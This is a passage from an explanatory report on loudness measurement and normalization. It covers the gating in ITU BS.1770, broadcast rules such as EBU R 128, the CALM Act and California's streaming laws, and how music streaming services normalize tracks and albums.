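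Averaging a whole programme this way would count its silences, so the current standard adds two gates, which are thresholds for excluding quiet stretches. The meter divides the programme into blocks of 400 milliseconds, with a new block starting every 100 milliseconds, and computes the loudness of each. It drops every block at or below −70 LUFS, which removes silence. It then averages the power of the remaining blocks, converts the result to LUFS and subtracts 10 to get the second threshold, called the relative gate. The final reading is the average over the blocks above both gates.

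If a track spends half its length at −10 LUFS and half at −30, the two levels correspond to powers of 0.1 and 0.001 (10 raised to a tenth of the level). These average 0.0505, or −13.0 LUFS. The relative gate is 10 LU below that, at −23.0 LUFS, so it excludes the quiet half and the track measures −10. A player aiming for −14 turns the track down by 4 dB. Without the relative gate, it would turn the track down by only 1 dB, leaving the loud half 3 dB louder.

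The next table repeats the calculation with the loud half fixed at −10 LUFS and the other half at different levels.

| Level of the quiet half | Average after the −70 gate | Relative gate | Final reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −12.6 | −22.6 | −12.6 |
| −22 | −12.7 | −22.7 | −12.7 |
| −23 | −12.8 | −22.8 | −10.0 |
| −30 | −13.0 | −23.0 | −10.0 |
| Silence | −10.0 | −20.0 | −10.0 |

Adding silence to a song no longer makes the rest play louder, but adding a moderately quiet passage still does. A song with soft verses therefore gets a louder chorus than a song at one constant level, which gives engineers a small reason to keep contrast in a recording. The reading also jumps by 2.7 units when the quiet half drops from −22 to −23, because the gate then excludes it. Such jumps are rare in real music because its blocks are spread over many levels and only a few lie near the gate.

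### Why the gate came later

The first edition had no gates. The clips in the listening tests were short and fairly even, so the tests could not show the effect of long silences. P/LOUD, a working group of European broadcasters, encountered the problem with the film *No Country for Old Men*, which has long stretches of little more than prairie wind. Grimm, Skovenborg and Spikofski (2010), in *Determining an Optimal Gated Loudness Measurement for TV Sound Normalization*, explain that these stretches lowered the film's average loudness. A station that matched the film to its commercials would have turned it up 4 or 5 dB too far, making the dialogue considerably louder than the advertising. The group thought broadcasters were unlikely to accept this.

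Lund adds the more basic objection that, without a gate, the result depends on how much silence the operator includes before and after the programme, which makes it hard for someone else to verify.

P/LOUD first considered measuring only the speech. Dolby had patented software for this, but in the group's trials it sometimes missed speech when music was playing, as is common in commercials. A gate with a fixed threshold was also unsuitable, because turning a programme up or down would change how much of it the gate removed. A relative gate avoids this because its threshold moves with the programme's level.

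To choose the threshold, the group imitated an evening of television. Fifty-four listeners from 14 European broadcasters and laboratories heard long excerpts from drama, sport, documentaries and classical music, alternating with commercials and promotional spots of under 30 seconds. They heard each sequence four times, leveled with a different gate each time, and ranked the versions by how little they wanted to adjust the volume. The researchers excluded nine people whose rankings were inconsistent. Relative gates at −6 and −10 ranked highest on average, with no significant difference between them. Of the two, only the −6 gate ranked significantly higher than a gate at −20, which hardly differs from having no gate. However, only 8 percent of listeners rated the −10 gate "poor", against 36 percent for the −20 gate.

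The ITU adopted −10 in March 2011. Lund, writing shortly before, called that value a possible "political compromise" and said that tests favored −8. The test Lund describes appears to be the one by Grimm and colleagues, which did not include a −8 gate, though Lund also cites independent studies. European broadcasters had started with −8, and a change log from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2023) dates their move to −10 to August 2011. Lavoie and Norcross (2010), working in Canada, report in *Subjective Evaluation of Gating Methods for Use with the ITU-R BS.1770 Loudness* that gating improved accuracy but that no combination of threshold and block length suited every case.

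The choice of gate hardly matters for most pop music. According to Lund's figures, a −8 gate raises the reading of "Rock 'n' Roll Train" by only 0.1 units, but it raises the reading of *The Matrix*, measured as a whole film, by 4 units.

### Peaks between the samples

BS.1770 also specifies a better way to measure peaks. The continuous sound wave can rise higher between two samples than at either of them, so a recording with no sample at full scale can still overload a converter during playback. The true peak is the highest point of the continuous wave, measured in dBTP. The meter estimates it by calculating extra points between the samples, usually three for each original sample.

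The largest possible error is 20 × log₁₀(cos(π*f*/*n*)) dB, where *f* is the tone's frequency as a fraction of the sampling rate and *n* is the number of points per original sample. For a tone at a quarter of the sampling rate, an ordinary peak meter (*n* = 1) can read 3 dB too low. With *n* = 4, the error is below 0.7 dB even at half the sampling rate, the highest frequency a digital recording can hold. True peak does not affect the loudness reading. Broadcasters need to limit it separately because turning up a quiet recording may push its peaks past full scale.

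### Sounding louder at the same reading

The formula is much simpler than the ear, so an engineer can look for sounds that seem louder than they measure, and treble is one candidate. Pestana, Reiss and Barbosa (2013), in *Loudness Measurement of Multitrack Audio Content using Modifications of ITU-R BS.1770*, asked 40 people, mostly students of audio, music or multimedia, to make the instruments in five songs equally loud. The instruments had already been set to the same meter reading, so a perfect meter would have left nothing to adjust. On average, listeners moved some instruments by more than 4 dB to match the voice and by more than 8 dB to match the bass drum. The meter tended to underestimate brighter instruments more, and brightness accounted for about half of the variation in the average errors.

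This suggests that a brighter mix could sound somewhat louder without a higher reading. The gain is probably small, because the same listeners' judgments closely matched the meter's readings on complete mixes, which are what labels release. The paper does not describe any of those mixes as an attempt to fool the meter, so the test does not show how much a determined engineer could gain.

Another method exploits the averaging. A 30-second commercial might have 27 seconds at −29 LUFS and a 3-second burst at −10. The average is about −19.5, which puts the relative gate just below −29, so the quiet part counts in full. If a station matches the commercial's reading to that of the surrounding programme, the burst plays about 9.5 dB above the programme's average. Lund therefore recommends a second limit for anything shorter than five minutes, under which the loudest 3 seconds may exceed the target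 by no more than 3 units. British commercial broadcasters had used such a rule since 2008.

The same effect can hurt an honest producer. ATSC's *Establishing and Maintaining Audio Loudness* (2026), the guide for American digital television, warns makers of film trailers that loud effects raise the reading of the whole trailer, so the station turns it down and the dialogue ends up too quiet. For long programmes, ATSC wants stations to measure the dialogue alone and says that the relative gate is no substitute for this. The gate excludes only quiet passages, so explosions still raise the reading. In surround sound, the meter also ignores the subwoofer channel, so bass placed there adds to what the audience hears without affecting the reading.

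The meter also overstates the loudness of music relative to speech. Norcross (2020), of Dolby Laboratories, ran a matching test much like the original, but with clips that contained only music. When music and speech had similar readings, listeners on average turned the music up another 3 to 4 dB before it seemed as loud as the speech. That is a large error for a radio station that alternates between songs and talk, but it matters much less in a contest between two songs, because an error that affects both equally gives neither an advantage.

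### Why an imperfect meter could serve

As in the label game, the meter only has to help make the reward for loudness smaller than its drawbacks. It cancels most of the advantage that limiting gives. Engineers can still gain some advantage through brightness or timing, but it is harder to get and appears to be smaller, at least for complete pieces of music. The ITU describes measured loudness as an estimate whose uncertainty depends on the listener, the material and the listening conditions.

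Agreement on one number also mattered more than accuracy. The ITU's standard is free to download and gives the full formulas, including the filter coefficients. The calculations are simple enough to run on inexpensive hardware. Anyone with a copy of a recording can measure it and should get the same result as the label, the station and the competitor. KitPlus' *The New ITU-R BS1770-2 Loudness Standard* describes a downloadable set of 16 tests that buyers can use to check whether a meter follows the 2011 edition.

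Before that edition, American practice depended in part on proprietary measuring technology, according to TV Technology's *New loudness metering standard*. Lund argues that a measurement standard is useful only if every manufacturer can comply without infringing a patent, and compares the alternative to paying to find out how long a meter is. Lund's employer, TC Electronic, had a stake in the standard because it sold loudness meters, had developed an earlier gate on which P/LOUD's was modeled, and had staff in the group. But its rivals could read the formula, build it into their own products and repeat the tests, so TC Electronic could not quietly adjust the measure in its own favor. The labels and advertisers who competed to be loud did not own the meter either.

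The ITU has been cautious about changing the standard. It has had six editions (2006, 2007, 2011, 2012, 2015 and 2023), and ATSC notes that the last three measure stereo and ordinary surround sound identically. A song measured under the 2012 edition therefore doesn't need measuring again. The ITU has said that it should consider an update if someone shows that a new method performs significantly better. An ITU listing (2026) shows that a working party received a preliminary draft revision in August 2026. A new formula would have to improve the readings enough to justify remeasuring millions of recordings.

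## Television: loudness rules for broadcasters and advertisers

Television broadcasters adopted the meter before music services did, mostly because of advertisements. American viewers have complained about loud commercials almost since commercial television began, according to *Implementation of the Commercial Advertisement Loudness Mitigation (CALM) Act* (2012) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcasting regulator.

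Advertisers have much the same incentive as record labels to be loud, because a commercial that is louder than the programme before it gets more attention. Broadcasters can turn down any commercial before it reaches the audience, but for decades they had no reliable way to decide by how much.

### Dialogue metadata

American digital television had a partial solution before the ITU's meter existed. Its sound format, Dolby Digital, carries a number called dialnorm (short for "dialogue normalization") alongside the audio. The number ranges from 1 to 31 and gives the average level of the speech in decibels below full scale. The receiver subtracts it from 31 and turns the sound down by the difference, so speech on every channel should come out at −31 dBFS. If the dialogue in a drama averages −27 dBFS, the station sends 27 and the receiver turns the drama down by 4 dB. A commercial with speech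 at −17 dBFS should carry 17, so the receiver turns it down by 14 dB.

This works only if the setting is right. If the station leaves it at 27 during the commercial, the receiver turns the commercial down by only 4 dB, and the commercial plays 10 dB louder than the drama.

Federal rules required a correct value, but many broadcasters did not know this and set up their equipment improperly. Many also had no way to measure average speech level, so loudness varied widely between channels. The recommended measurement used an older filter that suits speech but not music, so even a careful station could misjudge the loudness of a commercial full of music. Most of these errors seem to have come from ignorance rather than cheating, but a receiver can't detect a wrong value, and a value that is too high makes the sender louder.

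### Europe's fixed target

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) published its recommendation R 128 in August 2010. It sets a loudness target of −23 LUFS for every programme, measured from beginning to end with speech, music and effects included. A programme may miss the target by up to 0.5 units, or by up to 1 unit if it is live or otherwise hard to control. Its true peak must not exceed −1 dBTP.

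These numbers leave 22 dB between the measured loudness and the highest permitted peak. Suppose an advertiser limits a commercial until it measures −9 LUFS, as loud as the AC/DC track in Lund's comparison, with peaks at −1 dBTP. The station turns it down by 14 dB to reach the target. Its peaks then reach only −15 dBTP, so flattening them did not make the commercial any louder on air.

R 128 is a recommendation that the EBU can't enforce. France chose it in 2011 to support its existing audio laws, and other European countries began writing it into their audiovisual legislation in 2012. The British pay-television company Sky adopted it in 2013. Radio has been slower. The Bavarian public broadcaster BR switched its radio programmes at the end of 2015.

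Broadcasters also required programme makers to meet the standard, and some added to it. Austria's ORF set a lower peak limit of −3 dBTP for compressed file formats, and the Franco-German channel ARTE published guidelines on loudness range. Several broadcasters limit the loudest moments of commercials as well as their average loudness, as Lund recommends. The EBU has a separate supplement for short items such as commercials.

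Broadcasters can easily enforce the target through delivery conditions. Software can measure a finished file faster than real time, so a broadcaster can check each file on arrival and send it back or lower its volume if it is too loud. A fixed target also lets a producer check a commercial without knowing which programme it will interrupt.

A station would have found it harder to do this alone, because viewers switching from a louder channel would have heard a drop in level, much as a dynamic record sounds weak after a loud one. Joint adoption through the EBU and national laws reduced that risk. The dates above show that the standard spread, but not how closely each station keeps to it.

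### A voluntary practice becomes American law

The ATSC, which develops voluntary standards for American digital television, published its loudness guide, A/85, in November 2009. It replaced the old speech measurement with the ITU's meter and explained how to set dialnorm correctly. In December 2010, Congress passed the Commercial Advertisement Loudness Mitigation (CALM) Act, which directed the FCC to make A/85 mandatory for commercials. The FCC adopted its rules a year later and gave the industry until December 13, 2012, to comply.

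The rules apply to television stations and to cable and satellite companies. A commercial's average loudness must not exceed that of the surrounding programming. A commercial can comply and still startle people. If a film has loud battles and the break follows a whispered conversation, a commercial that matches the film's average will sound much louder than the scene before it.

The law also makes later versions of A/85 mandatory, so when the ATSC revised the guide in 2013, the FCC updated its rules the following year. This keeps the law current without a new vote in Congress, but it leaves much of the technical content to an organization whose members come from the regulated industries. In 2025, trade groups argued that the FCC had no power to tighten the rules, according to Communications Daily's *Industry Groups Say FCC Can't Tighten CALM Act Rules* (2025).

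Stations and cable companies are responsible even for commercials that someone else placed. For commercials they insert themselves, they can show compliance by routinely using suitable measuring equipment and keeping records of its maintenance and testing. For commercials already embedded in a network's feed, a cable company can rely on the network's certificate that they comply, as long as the company also makes spot checks when appropriate.

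The FCC mostly waits for complaints. Its staff look for a "pattern or trend" in them, a term the rules leave undefined because the judgment depends on facts such as the number of complaints relative to subscribers. If the FCC notifies a company of a pattern, the company has 30 days to carry out a 24-hour check of the channel. Fines are possible, but they would fall on the station or cable company, not the advertiser who made the loud commercial.

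### What the complaint counts can tell us

Complaint counts are the most convenient evidence on the American rules. TV Technology's *CALM Act facts revealed* gives a count from before the rules took effect, and Next TV's *FCC: Commercial Loudness Complaints Steadily Decrease* covers the first year. The most recent figures are in the notice that opened the FCC's 2025 inquiry, *Updates to the Commission's Rules Implementing the Commercial Advertisement Loudness Mitigation Act*.

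| Period | Complaints | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2012, before the rules | 192 | 64 |
| December 2012, when the rules took effect | 4,777 | 4,777 |
| December 2013 | 656 | 656 |
| 2022 | about 750 | 63 |
| 2023 | 825 | 69 |
| 2024 | at least 1,700 | 142 |

Complaints rose 75-fold in the month the rules began, much more likely because viewers had heard about the law and had a special new form that made complaining easier than because commercials had become louder or more numerous. Complaints would also have fallen as the publicity faded, so their steep fall in 2013 is weak evidence that commercials became quieter. The FCC nevertheless takes the drop as a sign of "real efforts" by the industry.

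By 2022 the monthly average of complaints was almost the same as before the rules, but this doesn't show that the rules failed. The complaint form may still have encouraged people to complain, while the move to streaming had reduced the audience for traditional television. We would need to measure the loudness of the commercials themselves to separate these effects.

Some accounts of the law's origin give a much larger number of complaints. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 96* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, says that the FCC received over 130,000 complaints in 2010, most of them about loud commercials, citing a newspaper report. That figure is hard to reconcile with only 192 complaints in one quarter of 2012, before the rules took effect. Cablefax's *FCC Adopts Rules to Implement CALM Act* also reports that complaints had fallen since 2009.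 The 2010 figure may count something else, and it would be a poor baseline for judging the law.

The industry disputes the recent figures too. The cable trade group NCTA called the 2024 count "dramatically out of sync" with the few complaints its members had received. The National Association of Broadcasters asked for the underlying data to find out how many complaints concerned broadcast stations. The FCC says only that the 1,700 complaints appear to relate to broadcast, cable and satellite television. Some viewers may have confused these with streaming services on the same screen.

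Few complaints seem to have led to action. By late 2013 the FCC had received almost 20,000 complaints, found at least one potential pattern and opened an investigation into a company it did not name, according to Next TV's *FCC Investigating Pattern Of CALM Act Complaints*. In 2021 Anna Eshoo, the congresswoman who wrote the CALM Act, asked the FCC to look into rising complaints and take enforcement action where appropriate. The FCC invited public comments that year but received few. The FCC may have acted rarely because most companies were complying, or because the complaints were spread over too many channels to form patterns.

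In its 2025 inquiry, the FCC also asked whether the standard should use something other than simple averaging, because it had heard anecdotal reports of commercials that open with a short, loud burst and still comply on average. Some European broadcasters already address this by limiting the loudest seconds, and the ATSC could add a similar limit to A/85. The inquiry proposed no specific rules for streaming services, although complaints about them were growing.

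### Streaming and the California law

The CALM Act does not cover streaming services, few of which carried advertisements when Congress passed it. Eshoo and Senator Sheldon Whitehouse introduced bills to extend it in 2023, but both died in committee. California then acted on its own. CalMatters (2025) reported that the idea came from a state senator's legislative director, whose baby woke up when a loud advertisement came on.

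The Motion Picture Association and the Streaming Innovation Alliance opposed the resulting bill, SB 576. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 576* (2025), they said that streaming services don't control the phones, tablets and televisions people watch on, and that too many companies take part in placing the advertisements.

The point about devices is weak, because a phone's volume setting affects the programme and the commercial equally. Placement is a more serious problem. A streaming service may choose a commercial only when someone starts watching, so the same file can interrupt a quiet drama in one home and an action film in another. But the service can measure programmes and commercials in advance and adjust them all to one loudness target. The opponents wrote in their letter that many services already adjusted loud commercials and followed voluntary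 industry guidelines, and concluded that a law was unnecessary. The committee's staff asked why the whole industry could not be held to these methods if they already existed.

No legislator voted against the bill in either final vote, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025. Since July 1, 2026, a streaming service with viewers in California may not play commercials louder than the video they accompany, "consistent with" the FCC's rules for television. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 576* (2025), sets no penalty, names no agency to check compliance, and expressly creates no right for private individuals to sue. The Assembly added the last provision and the delayed start, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 576* (2025). Enforcement presumably falls to public prosecutors.

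No enforcement action or independent test of streaming commercials seems to have become public in the law's first five months, so its effect is still unknown, but legislators have already extended it. *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026) reports that Newsom signed SB 96, which covers music and podcast services, on September 28, 2026. The bill also covers user-generated video platforms such as YouTube and TikTok, which SB 576 had left out. The new requirements take effect on January 1, 2027.

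When the Assembly committee considered SB 96 in July, nobody had registered opposition. The companies may have found compliance cheap, or they may not be very worried about a law without a stated penalty.

Other states can copy California because federal law blocks most state regulation of broadcast and cable television but not of streaming. The Illinois Senate passed a nearly identical bill in May 2026 that would take effect in July 2027, according to LegiList's *SB 3222* (2026). If more states follow, large streaming services will have little reason to treat viewers in California differently from viewers elsewhere.

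### Who measures, and what a breach costs

The three arrangements rely on the same kind of measurement but assign the work and the risk differently.

| | R 128 in Europe | CALM Act | SB 576 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who measures | The producer, then the broadcaster | The station or cable company, or the network that certifies its feed | The streaming service, in practice |
| Who can reject a loud commercial or turn it down | The broadcaster | The station or cable company, most easily for commercials it inserts itself | The streaming service or its advertising partners |
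| What prompts a check | Delivery of the file | Usually a pattern of complaints | Nothing specified |
| Cost of a breach | A returned file or a lower playback level, plus any national penalty | A spot check, an inquiry and possibly a fine | No penalty stated |

When a broadcaster checks every delivery, a loud commercial loses its advantage before anyone hears it, so the reward for loudness disappears even without a fine. Under a complaint system, the commercial has already had viewers' attention by the time the FCC looks for a pattern. To deter advertisers, such a system needs a reasonable chance of detection and a penalty large enough to matter, and the American record gives little sign of either.

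Complaints are still useful for finding commercials that comply with the rule on average loudness but annoy people anyway, but they can't show how many commercials break the rule. A regulator could find that out fairly cheaply by recording a random sample of commercials with the programmes around them and publishing the meter readings. Neither the FCC's rules nor the California law provides for such a survey.

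## Music streaming: turning every track to the same loudness

Music services removed much of the reward for loud records by adjusting the playback volume, which took no law, complaint procedure or promise from the labels. The player measures each track, or looks up an earlier measurement, and turns the volume up or down so that every track plays at the same loudness.

### Tags and tick boxes

David Robinson proposed a system of this kind for computer audio files in 2001, five years before the ITU published its meter, and called it ReplayGain. A program analyzes a whole track and estimates how loud it will sound, allowing for the ear's greater sensitivity to some frequencies. It then calculates the volume change needed to bring the track to a reference level and stores that number in the file as a tag, along with the track's peak level. If the tag is −6 dB, the player turns the track down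 by 6 dB. The player can also use the peak level to avoid turning a quiet track up so far that it clips. The audio data doesn't change, so a listener can restore the original volume by switching the feature off. Newer ReplayGain programs use the ITU's meter.

Apple added a similar feature, Sound Check, to iTunes in 2002. Listeners had to tick a box in the preferences, and iTunes then scanned their library at 50 to 100 tracks a minute. Apple kept the formula secret, but the mastering engineer Bob Katz put the resulting level at about −16.5 LUFS.

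Labels had little reason to worry about Sound Check, because listeners had to find it and turn it on. It could also lower heavily limited music by as much as 12 dB. Sound on Sound pointed out in 2014 that owners of portable players sold in Europe could not always turn the music back up, because manufacturers had capped the volume to protect hearing.

### From an option to a default

A streaming service can measure its whole catalogue and choose the default setting for every listener. Spotify normalized loudness from its launch. It started with ReplayGain at around −11 LUFS and later moved to the ITU's meter, according to Production Expert. *Spotify Lowers Normalization Level* (2017), by the loudness-meter company MeterPlugs, reported a change to −14 LUFS in July of that year. Spotify also used a limiter when raising quiet songs to its level, which could flatten drum hits that a label had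 left intact. It stopped using the limiter at the default setting in 2021.

Outsiders discovered that YouTube was evening out loudness by measuring it. In March 2015 Ian Shepherd, the founder of Dynamic Range Day, ran a playlist of current hits through a loudness meter. On CD, "Uptown Funk" by Mark Ronson and Bruno Mars measured −12 LUFS, Ellie Goulding's "Love Me Like You Do" −8 and Madonna's "Living for Love" −7. On YouTube all three played at around −14 LUFS. Production Advice's *YouTube just put the final nail in the Loudness War's coffin* (2015), published on Shepherd's website, dates the start of the change to "December 2015", which must be a slip for December 2014. The trade magazine TVBEurope also noted the change in 2015.

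YouTube applied loudness normalization unevenly at first. In 2017 it left some songs unmeasured for weeks, and the process seems to have stopped for much of August. Viewers can see the adjustment for each video in a panel called "Stats for nerds". One Metallica song played at 54 percent of its original amplitude, a cut of 5.3 dB.

Tidal added normalization in October 2016, using the ITU's formula, and made it the default in new installations of its mobile apps a year later. Apple came last, about twelve years after Vickers pointed to the Sound Check default. *Apple Switches to LUFS, Enables Sound Check by Default* (Shepherd, 2022) reported that Apple had turned Sound Check on by default and adopted the ITU's measure. The new default applied only to new installations, so the feature stayed off for people who already had it off.

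| Service | Playback level (LUFS) | Tracks below that level | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify | −14; subscribers can choose −11 or −19 | Turned up as far as their peaks allow | On by default in its apps |
| Apple Music | −16 | Turned up | On by default on new devices since 2022 |
| YouTube | −14 | Left alone | Always on |
| YouTube Music | −7 in 2023 | Left alone | An extra "Consistent volume" option began to appear in 2025 |
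| Tidal | −14 for the loudest song on an album | Left alone | On by default in new mobile installations since 2017 |
| Amazon Music | −14 | Left alone | A switch in its mobile apps |
| Bandcamp | None | Left alone | None |

Spotify gives its levels on its support pages. According to the distributor Unchained Music, only one other service publishes a figure. Amazon explains how to turn normalization on but doesn't give its target level. The remaining levels therefore come from outsiders who measure the players' output, and the companies can change these levels without notice. Two of the sources used here are not strong. The entries on quiet tracks at Apple and Amazon rest on AudioCalcs' *Loudness Target Calculator*, a web tool with figures from June 2026. The Bandcamp entry rests on Tutto Passa Studios' *Loudness Standards and Streaming Delivery*, which draws on discussions among mastering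 engineers.

YouTube's "stable volume" feature is easy to confuse with normalization. It keeps adjusting the level while a video plays, much as a compressor does, and YouTube leaves it off for official music videos.

### Two masters at the same loudness

Suppose a label has two masters of one song, both peaking at −1 dB. Master A is heavily limited and measures −8 LUFS, while master B is lightly limited and measures −14 LUFS. If a player doesn't adjust their volume, A sounds 6 dB louder. A player with a target of −14 LUFS turns A down by 6 dB and leaves B as it is. The two are then equally loud, so A's limiting gives it no loudness advantage. A's peaks now reach only −7 dB while B's still reach −1 dB, which gives B 6 dB more room for drum hits and accents.

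The result depends on the player's target.

| Player | Master A: loudness, peak | Master B: loudness, peak | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No normalization | −8, −1 | −14, −1 | 6 dB |
| YouTube Music, turning down only above −7 | −8, −1 | −14, −1 | 6 dB |
| Spotify's "Loud" setting, −11 | −11, −4 | about −11, −1 | about 0 |
| Target of −14 | −14, −7 | −14, −1 | 0 |
| Target of −16 | −16, −9 | −16, −3 | 0 |

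Spotify's "Loud" setting raises B by 3 dB. This would push its peaks past full scale, so Spotify applies a limiter, which removes up to 3 dB of B's advantage in peaks. Only paying subscribers can choose this setting.

Commercial recordings show the same effect. Sound on Sound compared Chris de Burgh's "Devil's Eye", from an early 1980s CD, with a recent remaster of Grand Prix's "Samurai" that measured 11 dB louder. At matched loudness, the de Burgh track's peaks were about 9 dB higher, and the magazine's writer found the Grand Prix track flat by comparison. That is one person's opinion of two different songs, but it fits Croghan's results at matched levels. With normalization, ordinary listeners also hear tracks at roughly matched loudness, as Croghan's test subjects did.

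Normalization removes the reward for loudness only above the target. On a service that never turns tracks up, a track with measured loudness *L* plays at *L* or at the target *T*, whichever is lower. When *T* is −14 LUFS, mastering a track at −8 instead of −14 doesn't make it play any louder, but mastering it at −14 instead of −20 makes it play 6 dB louder. Turning up quiet tracks closes only part of this gap. In its own example, Spotify raises a track at −20 LUFS with peaks at −5 dB only to −16 LUFS, because it leaves 1 dB free below full scale.

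A lower loudness target leaves more room for peaks, so more dynamic tracks can reach it without limiting. If peaks may not exceed −1 dB, a target of −14 LUFS allows a peak-to-loudness ratio of up to 13 dB. A target of −16 LUFS allows 15 dB, and the European broadcasting target allows 22 dB. The music services chose higher levels than broadcasters because many phones and portable players can't amplify a quiet signal enough. AES's *Recommendations for Loudness of Internet Audio Streaming and On-Demand Distribution* (2021) treats its recommended levels as a temporary concession to such devices and proposes lowering them by 6 dB once better devices are common.

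### Songs or whole albums

The simplest method, track normalization, brings every song to the same loudness. This is a problem for albums, because a band may want a ballad to be quieter than the song before it. Album normalization measures the album and adjusts all its songs by the same amount, which preserves those differences. If an album's songs range from −11 to −16 LUFS and the service uses album normalization to bring the loudest to −14, every song drops by 3 dB and the quietest plays at −19. If the service instead uses track normalization to bring each song to −16, the loudest drops by 5 dB and the quietest doesn't change, so both play at the same loudness.

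Because of this, Tidal hesitated to normalize by default, and it asked Eelco Grimm, a Dutch researcher who had helped develop the broadcasters' loudness measurements, to find a solution. In *Analyzing Loudness Aspects of 4.2 Million Musical Albums* (2019), Grimm compared the loudest and quietest songs on each album in Tidal's catalogue. Only 2 percent of the albums had all their songs at the same loudness, so track normalization would have changed the relative loudness of songs on nearly every album.

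The best approach was less obvious for playlists that mix songs from different albums. Grimm tested this with songs from 12 albums on which the loud and soft songs were 7 to 10 dB apart. He made two shuffled playlists, one normalized by track to make every song equally loud and one normalized by album, and sent them to 38 people without telling them which was which. Album normalization received 71 percent of the votes. Another 10 percent of the listeners said they would prefer it as the default, and the two groups together give the 80 percent reported in Grimm Audio's *Recommendation for loudness normalization by Music Streaming Services* (2017). Shepherd, one of the 38 listeners, wrote about the test in *TIDAL's SOLUTION TO THE PROBLEM OF LOUDNESS NORMALISATION* (2017). He was surprised that the track-normalized songs did not sound equally loud to him. Songs meant to be loud seemed too quiet,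 and soft ones too loud.

The test was small, and at least one participant campaigned for normalization and belonged to the same pressure group as Grimm. The albums were also extreme cases, which made the difference between the methods easy to hear. The results are weaker evidence about typical albums, where the difference may hardly matter.

Grimm also recommended setting the level by the loudest song on the album, whereas Apple and Spotify used the album's average at the time. Averaging lets a label make a single play louder by surrounding it with quieter songs. If an album has nine songs at −16 LUFS and a single at −8, all of equal length, it averages about −14. A service with a −14 target leaves that album almost unchanged, so the single plays at about −8. On a rival album with all ten songs at −8, the service turns every song down to −14, about 6 dB quieter than the first album's single.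 If the service goes by the loudest song instead, the loudest songs on both albums play at −14.

Grimm proposed playing that loudest song at −14 LUFS on phones and at −18 or lower on home equipment. Tidal adopted the recommendation and has reported good results. In the discussion *TIDAL upgrade their loudness normalization*, a representative of Roon, which makes music-player software, confirmed that the loudness figure Tidal supplied for each song had changed from a track value to an album value. Spotify still switches between methods, normalizing by album when someone plays an album in order and by track for playlists and shuffled songs.

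### Why the services could act without the labels

A streaming service can easily change how loud its recordings play. Spotify measures each track when it arrives and adjusts the volume during playback, without altering the file. If it chooses a new level, as it did in 2017, the change applies to every recording already in the catalogue, and labels do not have to remaster anything.

The services also had their own reason to even out loudness. Listeners who go from a quiet song to a very loud one have to adjust the volume, and Shepherd calls such jumps a major source of complaints. When The Music Network, an Australian trade publication, asked Spotify about its lower loudness level, the company spoke only of testing features "to benefit its users". Playing tracks at the same loudness kept customers comfortable, which was the services' main aim, and also served the campaigners' goal of preserving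 the dynamics of recordings.

Streaming services can turn a loud master down, so they don't need to require a particular loudness, and nobody had to persuade the labels or check on them. AES's *Audio Loudness in Production, Mastering and Distribution* quotes a mastering engineer who says that no streaming service has such a requirement, except Apple for its surround-style "immersive" format.

A few streaming companies could also change what most online listeners heard. Turn Me Up! had tried to win over record makers one album at a time. In 2017, Grimm, Katz, Shepherd and Matt Mayfield instead petitioned the streaming services, according to Production Expert's *Bring Peace To The Loudness Wars*.

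Those companies faced a milder version of the labels' problem, because a service that plays everything at −16 sounds quieter than one that plays everything at −11. After Tidal's change, other services were interested in Grimm's method but said they would adopt it only as an official standard of the Audio Engineering Society, according to Grimm Audio's *AES td1008 ends the loudness war in music* (2021). They may have been unwilling to lower their volume alone, or may have wanted the authority of a standard. The society had already issued a first version, *Recommendation for Loudness of Audio Streaming and Network File Playback* (Katz, Byers and colleagues, 2015). Spotify, Apple and YouTube joined the group that revised it, and from April 2020 its drafters met twice a week.

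The 2021 revision recommends album normalization with the loudest song at −14, even for shuffled songs. If a service can't do that, it recommends −16 for every track. The revision became a full standard, AES77, in 2023. The companies that helped write it have only partly followed it. Spotify brings single tracks to −14, not −16, and YouTube Music was still using −7 later that year.

### Where a loud master still gains

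Some listeners switch normalization off. The producer Mike Dean, who has worked with Beyoncé and Kanye West, urged his followers to do so on every service, MusicRadar reported. Taylor Swift fans gave each other the same advice when her new recording of *Speak Now* sounded muted on Spotify. A writer for Tom's Guide tried it and heard a "subtle but noticeable difference". Turning normalization off also makes a loud record several decibels louder, which would be enough to make it seem better, so such reports can't show that normalization harms the music. Few people seem to change the setting. MeterPlugs (2021) said that 17 percent of Spotify users change it, but gave no source, and some of those users may only have chosen a different level.

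Many players lack loudness normalization. Spotify does not apply it in its web player or on other companies' televisions and speakers, and the Apple Music website did not apply it in 2022. Ordinary CD players play each disc at the loudness the label chose.

YouTube Music leaves a larger gap. In 2023 it turned down only tracks above −7 LUFS, so Skrillex's "Bangarang", at −5.3 LUFS, lost 2.3 dB there and more than 8 dB on YouTube's main site. Production Advice's *YouTube Music DOES Use Loudness Normalization... but not much ! (Yet)* (2023) suggests that the high threshold is a simple way to spare listeners the worst jumps in volume without changing the balance between songs on an album, since YouTube treated every song as a separate video and had no album mode. In April 2025 the company began offering a few users a "Consistent volume" option, according to Android Authority (2025).

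Nobody knows exactly how much listening is normalized. Shepherd's *Streaming Loudness in 2022 is 95 Percent Normalized* (Production Advice, 2022) starts from about 435 million users of music services, 72 percent of them on services that normalize by default. Adding YouTube's two billion users brings the share to 95 percent. Shepherd calls this estimate "almost certainly wrong", because it counts people rather than hours, double-counts anyone who uses both YouTube and Spotify, and treats everyone on YouTube as a music listener. The 72 percent figure is safer, but it also assumes that everyone keeps the default setting.

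Even partial normalization might be enough to remove the incentive for loud masters. In the label game, a label that made a loud master lost 2 points and took 3 from its rival. If a share *p* of listening is normalized, the label can expect to take only 3 × (1 − *p*) points, which is less than the 2 it loses once *p* passes one third. At 72 percent, it would take 0.84. Those payoffs are invented, though, and if the label lost only half a point, *p* would have to exceed 83 percent. The calculation also assumes that labels care about what the public hears. Artists and executives approve a record before any streaming service has it, and if they compare test masters on a player without normalization, the louder one still has its full advantage.

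## Have recordings become less loud since normalization?

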